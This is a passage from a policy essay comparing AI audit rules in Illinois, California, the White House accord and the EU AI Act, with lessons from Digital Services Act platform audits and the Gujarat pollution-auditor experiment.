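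Officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect first. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

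This kind of shutdown power depends on how dangerous a failing is, not on how often it recurs. A developer that left the same agents unmonitored for three years might never trigger it, because no single year's finding would prove an imminent threat, while another developer might trigger it at its first audit. Both results are reasonable for an emergency power, but the state would still need a lesser sanction for failings that persist without becoming emergencies.

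None of this is law. Legislators could start introducing bills on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December, so the auditors should start work about a year before the Illinois duty begins. Each company also aims to have a board committee review compliance.

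The accord does not define a qualified auditor, and the uneven rigour that Desai warns of would especially be a problem for repeat findings. If one auditor reviews documents in the first year and another tests monitoring software in the second, their findings can hardly be compared. A company could also replace an auditor that had found a fault with one that defined its task more narrowly.

Because the accord is voluntary, a second adverse audit carries no legal penalty under it. The board committee could demand a correction and might have the influence to get one, particularly if the first report had already warned its members. But the committee is part of the company, and outsiders would have to rely on it to act.

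State law could apply to some of signatories' public statements. From January 2027, Illinois can penalize a large frontier developer that makes a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This would apply to a company that announced a clean audit under the accord while concealing a serious finding, but not to a company that said nothing.

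A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois requirements in practice. The Act lets developers comply by following federal law or guidance that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, but only if that law or guidance requires independent third-party audits. The accord probably would not qualify because it does not require audits. Developers that want a single national rule would have to accept one that requires audits, or continue to follow the Illinois rules separately.

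### The texts side by side

| Text | Who must be audited | By whom | Against what | Who sees the report | What a bad report triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The Act's framework and transparency duties, including the developer's own framework | The developer; the public and the state see a redacted copy | Possible civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation; no duty to correct |
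| California SB 813 | Nobody | An IVO, if the developer chooses one | Criteria and methods to be settled | No rule on publishing client findings | Nothing automatic; an audit can be relevant in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | A registered auditor | State law and suitable industry standards | The developer | Suggested measures; no duty to adopt them |
| California's November proposals (not law) | Major frontier developers | A licensed IVO | Baseline standards set by the state | State regulators, unredacted | Emergency shutdown, but only for grave and urgent danger |
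| White House accord | The six signatories, by promise | An external auditor, not defined | Commitments under the accord | A board committee is to review compliance | No legal penalty |

### Should private verifiers do the state's work?

Under California's approach, private firms examine developers and the state examines the firms. One reason to prefer this to government inspectors is that private firms can probably hire the few qualified people faster than a state agency can, and pay them more. Several firms can also try different methods. SB 813 allows this by letting applicants propose their own metrics and requiring the agency to revise its criteria as technology changes. A method written into a statute would take much longer to replace.

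The state would also have a sanction it could realistically use. Officials may hesitate to shut down a model that thousands of businesses rely on, but suspending one verifier would cause far less disruption. The threat of suspension could make verifiers more careful, if the agency can recognise careless work.

The most serious objection is that developers could capture the verifiers, who would need a developer's goodwill to be hired again, much as embedded evaluators need it to keep their access. Research on auditors in other industries supports this concern. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but auditors could still hope for another contract.

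Developers will also help to shape the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California bills, and the working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies may want credible audits, and it would be hard to write good criteria without people who know the systems, so their support does not prove that the bills are weak. But because developers are involved, the agency needs its own technical staff who can tell when a proposed standard merely describes what developers already do, even though delegating the testing reduces the expertise the state needs.

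Dropping the liability protection probably reduced the risk of capture, because a certificate that shielded developers from lawsuits would have given them a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. But developers now have little legal reason to hire an IVO, and a voluntary scheme without clients would produce no findings. Requiring audits would solve this without restoring the liability protection.

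Small auditors and small AI developers could both suffer. A registration fee is harder for a small auditor to afford than for a large accounting firm. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) relays the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000. The enacted version may cost less and the state may pay part, but fees near that level would drive out many small research groups. The revenue threshold exempts small AI developers from the Illinois duty. In California, they could still feel pressure to buy audits if customers came to expect them, and the price could ruin a start-up even if OpenAI could easily afford it.

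The California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection to an earlier version of AB 1405. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality, and warned that a registry without them would create distrust. The warning is reasonable, because buyers may mistake a registration number for a mark of quality. But waiting for mature standards would let auditors sell their work without registering in the meantime, and the rules against auditors reviewing their own work or negotiating for a job during an audit do not depend on knowing how to test a model.

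The November report suggests that the state could consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer pick their own. An auditor that did not need to please the developer would have less reason to overlook a fault or to treat last year's fault as new. Assignment would work best if each auditor also received its predecessor's full report. California's existing laws and the Illinois Act require neither step.

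## What does European law require, and what have its yearly platform audits shown?

European law, unlike the American texts, provides for certificates, and it requires certifiers to act if a system stops meeting the rules. But the certificates cover only some AI products, such as facial-recognition software, so a frontier developer may never need one. For the most capable models, the European Union expects developers to bring in outside evaluators, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers that break the rules.

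A separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. These audits do not lead to a certificate either. But the platforms have had to publish their audit reports since 2024, so outsiders can try to track a failing from one year to the next.

### When a provider needs an outside certifier

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are stand-alone and have sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must establish that the system meets the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

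Most providers of stand-alone systems make this assessment themselves, which ISO and IEC would call a first-party check. For instance, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system and technical documents, then declares that the product complies.

Biometric systems, such as face-recognition software, are subject to a stricter rule. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a provider that has applied the relevant harmonised standards may either assess itself or use a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated. Harmonised standards are European standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has cited them in the EU's Official Journal. The provider must use a notified body if those standards do not exist or it followed them only in part,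 according to a summary by The Art of Service. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing approval procedure. The European Commission's *Article 43* also lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to other stand-alone systems.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It can run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. After issuing the certificate, it periodically re-audits the quality management system. The procedure covers more than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which certifies only the management system.

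### How a provider can lose its certificate

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for stand-alone systems. The notified body can extend it after re-assessment.

Under Article 44, if the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider takes appropriate corrective action by a deadline the body sets. The body must respond in proportion to the failing and give reasons.

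Article 44 does not require the notified body to take earlier lapses into account, so a provider could let the same control fail every year, repair it before each deadline and keep its certificate. The body could decide that a third repair was not "appropriate" because the first two had not lasted. But another body might accept the repair, and the Act does not require either to escalate.

The Act makes it harder to escape a bad result by changing certifiers. Notified bodies must tell one another which approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45*. A notified body that loses its designation must inform its clients within 10 days, and the authority that designated it must assess the effect on the certificates it issued, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* explains.

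### Which changes require a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose a company sells facial-recognition software that keeps learning from new images. If the company described this learning and its limits in the documents for the original assessment, an update within those limits does not require another assessment. If the company later adapts the software to infer people's emotions, the software needs a new assessment because its intended purpose has changed.

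Having the provider and the assessor agree in advance on what may change is a sensible way to keep conclusions from lapsing with every update. It works best when the provider can predict how the system will develop. It also depends on who decides whether an unplanned change affects compliance. A notified body makes that decision for systems it has certified, but a provider that assessed its own product also judges its own changes.

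### The dates have moved, and the standards are late

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So nobody can expect a useful record of repeat findings under this regime before the end of the decade.

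According to the law firm Freshfields, one reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards would not have been ready. European standards bodies published one on quality management in July 2026, but providers also need standards for the Act's other requirements. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are finished.

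If they are not, providers of biometric systems could no longer choose to assess themselves and would all have to use notified bodies. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems would still assess themselves, but with less guidance on what the law requires.

### General-purpose models have evaluators but no certificate

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on what they are for, so a frontier model is not usually high-risk in itself. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

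The code's safety and security chapter asks developers who sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. Evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. The developer includes any available evaluator reports in the model report it sends to the AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these rules.

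Under one of two exceptions, the outside evaluation can be skipped if the developer shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process. This avoids repeating work on a minor variant, but the developer makes the comparison without an outside evaluator.

A developer can also go without an evaluator if it made reasonable efforts to find a qualified one and failed. It must explain this in its report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, some developers may be able to use this exception in good faith for years. A developer could also make the exception more likely to apply by offering terms that qualified evaluators refuse.

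The outside evaluators are asked to test the model, but not to check whether the company kept the promises in its safety framework. The auditors in Illinois will check that.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, this is far more than the $3 million maximum in Illinois. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, so a failing left uncorrected for years should bring a larger one. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

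The EU does not certify AI developers' safety practices, so a developer that fails an outside evaluation loses no formal status. It faces formal consequences only if the Commission uses its powers.

### How the platform audits work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they meet their obligations under the act, which range from publishing a contact address to reducing systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content.

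The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each obligation: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to write an audit implementation report. In it, the company must either adopt each recommendation or justify its refusal and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

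Overall opinions are not very informative under these rules. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions among 23 services in the second round, and its percentages for the first round imply 16 among 19. A platform with one badly worded notice can receive the same overall opinion as one that neglects children's safety, so the results for individual obligations are more informative.

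### X: two findings that disappeared from view

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. The resulting report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), was negative overall, with negative conclusions on at least four obligations. X responded to these conclusions in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), then switched to BDO for the second audit.

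| Obligation | FTI's finding in 2024 | X's answer | BDO's conclusion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on content moderation (Article 15.1) | Negative: the report omitted the grounds for users' complaints and the error rates of automated tools | Promised to add the grounds for complaints and details of automated tools and safeguards | Positive or positive with comments |
| Acting on knowledge of illegal content (16.3) | Negative: X did not check whether content illegal in one country was also illegal in others | Offered to discuss the matter with the Commission | Positive or positive with comments |
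| Assessing systemic risks (34.2) | Negative: the assessment was not rigorous enough | Refused the recommendations | None |
| Reducing systemic risks (35.1) | Negative: the measures were ineffective | Refused the recommendations | None |

In the first row, X may have just fixed the problem, since it promised a specific change and the next auditor did not find the obligation unmet. The second row is harder to interpret because the negative conclusion disappeared even though X announced no change of its own. FTI had conceded that its recommendation could conflict with other parts of the DSA and urged the Commission to discuss the problem with platforms, so BDO may have read the obligation differently.

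The two findings on systemic risk were the most serious. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X justified its refusal by citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI.

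In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), BDO gave no conclusion on 10 obligations, including the two on systemic risk, because the Commission was investigating them. BDO gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 others. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred during the year, so BDO checked only how X had designed its procedures.

X therefore had no negative conclusions and no recorded repeat findings in 2025, although BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the 10 obligations it could not assess. BDO did not establish that X had fixed its risk assessment, so FTI's findings should have stayed open until someone confirmed the fix.

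Changing auditors is not wrong in itself, and some EU audit rules require it. Still, Albert notes that only two of the 19 companies in the first two rounds, X and AliExpress, changed auditors. BDO also belonged to an industry group that had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in such cases, so X could have expected the result.

Another weakness is that an auditor can grade an obligation positively without evidence, which gives the company a reason not to change. X's auditor, FTI, could not verify that X reviewed complaints involving high-profile accounts by the same criteria as other complaints. FTI wrote that it had no evidence for either a positive or a negative finding, but graded the obligation "positive with comments". X then declined to change its process, citing the positive finding as one reason.

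### Pornhub: the same failing twice

Pornhub is a clearer case of a repeat finding. Its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adult users' privacy. FTI, its auditor that year, rejected that reasoning.

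Pornhub may be partly right, since people can easily move to sites with fewer safeguards. But a company that disagrees with a requirement can make the same argument every year, and the auditor can only repeat the finding because the audit has no way to settle the disagreement. The Commission has to decide whether the company's alternative is good enough.

### Did the Commission act?

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, a year after FTI's report became public. The fine concerned advertising transparency and a verification badge that misled users, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. It did not cover X's compliance with its systemic-risk duties, which FTI had strongly criticized and the Commission was still investigating. The audit cannot have prompted the Commission's case against X, which opened in December 2023, before FTI began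 work.

The fine also gives a rough test of FTI's accuracy. FTI had found that X lacked sufficient controls against deceptive design, which fits the Commission's objection to the badge. But FTI, the most critical auditor of the first round, was more lenient than the Commission on X's public archive of advertisements, another issue behind the fine. It concluded that X complied with the duty to keep an archive, although it warned that users might find it impractical.

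In Pornhub's case too, the Commission acted without waiting for an auditor to find the same failing twice, opening formal proceedings over the protection of minors in May 2025, before the company had published its first audit.

The Commission can act without an audit. KPMG reports that Temu, an online marketplace, had not published one by December 2025. The Commission still fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). In November it issued preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate. One complaint was that Temu punished individual shops rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one shop could keep selling through others.

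The public record does not show that a second negative audit conclusion has any automatic consequence under the DSA. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and audits may help it decide what to investigate. But it opened its cases against X and Pornhub independently of any repeat negative conclusion.

### Are platforms improving?

KPMG's totals suggest that platforms' compliance is improving. Between the first and second rounds of audits, the share of positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG audits platforms under the Digital Services Act, so it has some interest in showing that the system works, but its figures come from published reports.

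More importantly, the percentages evidently exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the positive, commented and negative shares add up to 100% each year. When BDO declined to assess X's systemic-risk duties, two negatives dropped out of the calculation and the overall result looked better. Four platforms also joined in the second round, so the two years cover different groups. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the totals don't show how much.

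Some failings persisted across the industry. Platforms struggled most in 2025 with Article 16.5, which requires them to promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on it in 43% of reports. KPMG found more negatives on these notices than the year before and "limited evidence of durable remediation". This is surprising because writing a clear notice is much easier than measuring a platform's effect on elections. A good first audit also did not reliably predict a good second one. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025.

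### Who sets the criteria?

The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors for failing to set proper audit criteria, testing too little and examining systemic risks only superficially. Albert similarly found that most auditors checked whether a platform had documented a risk process and linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom judged whether the platform had found the right risks or whether its countermeasures worked.

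In BDO's audit, X was responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. BDO still had to form its own opinion, but a company has an obvious advantage when it helps define compliance. An AI developer judged against its own safety framework has a similar advantage, though a platform, unlike the developer, cannot remove the underlying duty, which is set by law.

X's two auditors also followed different professional standards. FTI used guidelines for auditing information systems, while BDO used an international standard for assurance work by accountants. That makes it harder to tell whether a changed conclusion reflects a change at X or a change of method. For example, FTI found that X's controls to protect minors were insufficient, while BDO's conclusion on the same duty a year later was either positive or positive with comments.

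Auditors can fairly reply that the law gave them little guidance. There was no agreed measure of whether a platform adequately protects public debate, and an auditor that invented one would have been open to challenge. Public guidance can help. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are not binding, but they give auditors a benchmark that the audited company did not write. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines.

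### Should auditors stay silent during an investigation?

The industry group's advice to withhold conclusions has affected other companies besides X. In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers, declining to give an opinion, on the systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if they approve something the Commission later condemns.

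The first argument has some force, but it would justify a qualified conclusion better than no conclusion. Auditors never see all the evidence, but they can state what they examined and what might change their conclusions. FTI did roughly this in its audit of X, where it gave its conclusions and noted that they did not prejudge any Commission proceedings.

Missing audit opinions also matter because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects a problem. AliExpress's first auditor, for example, gave no opinion on its systemic-risk duties, and the Commission has since fined the company €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Investigations and appeals can take years, and a platform might go through several audits in that time without anyone recording whether an earlier failing continued.

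On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties that come with this designation, including yearly audits. The auditor will examine how OpenAI handles risks such as harm to minors and to users' mental well-being, but not whether it follows its own framework for dangerous capabilities.

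The Commission has not yet decided whether auditors may withhold conclusions in this way. It opened a public call for evidence on the DSA on 4 December and aims to complete its evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). ChatGPT's first audit report will probably appear after that.

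## Do audits make firms safer, and what keeps auditors honest?

The DSA audits cannot show whether auditing makes a company safer, because every platform above the size threshold must be audited, which leaves no similar unaudited platforms for comparison. Researchers have made such comparisons for factories and other workplaces. The strongest study comes from Gujarat, in western India. Auditors there often invented their results when the plants chose and paid them. A new way of hiring auditors made their reports more accurate and led the worst polluters to cut their pollution.

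### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

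Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
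- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported only 7% of soot and dust readings at these plants as above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by 81%.

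Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported fewer plants as compliant under the new one, so better auditors moving to the new system cannot explain this result. But the reform did not end false reporting. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off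 the electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over it.

The effect on auditors' honesty is better established than the size of the effect on pollution. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values reduces the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

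The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. The parts probably depended on one another. A plant could have bribed a well-paid auditor if nobody had checked the readings, and checks alone would have been weak if lenient auditors could still expect plants to rehire them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change.

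### Do more inspections reduce harm?

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator's recently retired staff raised government inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results in which the extra visits led to more citations for violations but no statistically significant fall in pollution. The researchers attributed this to penalties still being several steps away from an inspection, so plants had little to fear from more citations.

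Inspections worked better in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones it had not selected. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The effect lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or closed firms, but their estimate for sales was imprecise, ranging from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

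The researchers did not know which firms had been in the regulator's draw, so they had to find a comparison group themselves. Because this made the study not quite a randomised trial, the US Department of Labor rates its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". But the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

Levine and his co-authors counted insurance claims instead of the injuries in firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs. Injuries can then seem to rise when only the record-keeping has improved. Similarly, if staff at an AI developer log twice as many incidents in the year after an audit, they may just be recording incidents they would previously have left out.

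The two inspection studies do not necessarily conflict. The Gujarat plants already received about two inspections a year, so two more may have added little, while the comparison firms in California had gone at least two years without one. Both studies concern state inspectors, not private auditors. For AI, they suggest only that outside checks can reduce harm, and that finding more problems does not guarantee a reduction.

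### What affects how many violations auditors report

The Gujarat auditors were often dishonest, but honest auditors can also miss problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all of them, mostly for brands checking how their suppliers treated workers. The audits recorded an average of 6.5 violations each. The study compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not explain the results.

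| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| An all-female team instead of an all-male one | 6% more |
| A mixed team instead of an all-male one | 7% more |
| One more in-house training course for the best-trained member | 0.14 more per audit |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each extra year of experience added less than the one before. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Training in the work itself therefore seems to matter more than general education. This is relevant to AI because audits there need both technical and assurance skills, and few people have both. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to test internal controls, but that neither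 background qualifies someone to assess everything.

These results are weaker than those from Gujarat because the researchers did not assign the auditors and had no independent measurement of factory conditions. If an audit reported fewer violations, the auditor may have been less careful or the factory may have improved. The company told the researchers that it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes serious bias less likely but does not rule it out.

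A factory's fourth audit found 2.8 fewer violations on average than its first, even after researchers adjusted for returning auditors. The reason is again uncertain, since the factories may have either fixed problems or learned what auditors look for. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) notes that it is unclear whether the codes and monitoring that companies adopt to protect their reputations can raise labour standards.

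Who paid for the audit made an 8% difference, which is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so most factories could not seek out a lenient auditor even when they paid. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things, but it suggests that letting firms choose and dismiss their auditors harms audits more than having firms pay for them.

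### Three failures of assurance

In 2012, auditors certified that Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers there. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson, but Short and colleagues recount that some of the workers who died could not escape because the emergency exits were locked and the windows barred.

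The standard already prohibited those conditions, so a stricter one would not have helped. The inspection failed. The auditors may have missed the locked exits, visited when they were open, or seen them and not reported them. RINA, the Italian certifier, had relied on a local partner for the inspection instead of sending its own staff.

In the second case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company for years without discovering the switch. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

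The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, examined how PIP was supposed to make implants but did not establish what was inside the ones it sold. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. EU law now requires surprise audits of medical device makers.

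In the third case, the auditor examined a company's privacy controls but missed the misuse of user data. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Facebook to have an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users.

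The weaknesses were in the evidence and the criteria. PwC tested controls that Facebook had designed, against Facebook's own account of its programme. When the FTC replaced the order in 2019, as part of a $5 billion settlement, it required the assessor to gather and test evidence independently and not to rely primarily on statements by management. The FTC can also remove the assessor. These changes suggest that the agency thought the earlier order lacked such safeguards.

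The audited company was the auditor's client in all three cases. Paying the auditors from a central pool would not have been enough, because TÜV Rheinland would still have announced its visits and PwC would still have tested the controls Facebook chose. Surprise checks by a second team might well have caught the locked exits and the wrong silicone. Three well-known failures do not show how often certification fails, because harm that audits prevent goes unreported.

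### How far frontier AI resembles Gujarat

The success of the Gujarat reform depended on local conditions, only some of which hold for frontier developers.

| Condition in Gujarat | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| A second team could repeat a measurement within days | For some claims, such as whether an agent's monitor raises alarms, but not for safety culture |
| Hundreds of plants and at least 34 audit firms | No: there are a handful of developers and few qualified auditors |
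| A central fee could cover the full cost of the work | Yes, the money is small for a frontier developer |
| The checkers did not compete with the auditors for clients | Only partly, because the same experts could end up in both roles |
| The regulator punished the worst offenders severely | Not yet |
| Auditors had been inventing results | There is no published evidence of this |

The last row is a reason not to expect similar reforms in AI to cut false reports by 81%. Outside evaluators of AI models are more likely to accept a narrow scope, soften a sentence or leave out a doubtful result than to make up a number. A second team can catch a made-up number by repeating the measurement, but it is much harder to prove that an auditor should have asked another question.

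Enforcement is a bigger problem. Honest audit reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because dirty plants expected the regulator to act on the findings. The White House accord has no legal penalty, and the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028. Reforming how auditors are hired could therefore make reports on AI developers more accurate without making the developers much safer.

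Participation matters too. About 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the reform did not change this. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. A voluntary AI scheme could have the same weakness, because developers with poor safety practices have more reason not to join.

### Paying auditors from a central pool

Brundage and colleagues want the industry to urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The obvious candidate is a central pool. Each developer would pay a levy, perhaps based on its revenue or computing power but not on the audit's findings, and an independent body would use the money to hire the auditors.

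A fixed fee suited Gujarat because every audit involved the same three visits and the same list of pollutants. An auditor at an AI developer may find an unexplained gap in the logs and need another month to investigate it. Under a fixed fee, the auditor would lose money by investigating. The pool should therefore keep a reserve that auditors can draw on without the developer's consent. Fees must also be high enough to pay for real testing, since the Gujarat auditors who charged less than the cost of a proper audit often did not do one.

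Paying auditors from a central pool would not stop a developer from retaliating against them in other ways, such as refusing them access. METR, for example, takes no payment from developers for its assessments but still needs them to grant access. A pool would work only if developers also had to admit whichever auditor it sent.

### Random assignment and rotation

Because auditors in Gujarat were assigned at random, a plant could not pick its auditor, and an auditor had little reason to please any particular plant. In the second year, 27 audit firms worked under the new system, so each had very roughly a one in 27 chance of being assigned to the same plant again. If frontier AI had three qualified auditors, the chance would be one in three. Excluding auditors with conflicts of interest could leave only one to choose from.

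Random assignment may not be the most important part, because a public body could instead assign auditors by expertise, so that a specialist in biological risks is not sent to review computer security. The developer would still be unable to dismiss an auditor who found something embarrassing, and that protection does not require a large market of auditors.

Assignments would probably have to last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods in complex settings, such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books. A frontier developer's systems are at least as hard to learn. The drawback of long assignments is that auditors become familiar with the client, and the supply-chain audits suggest that returning auditors report slightly fewer violations.

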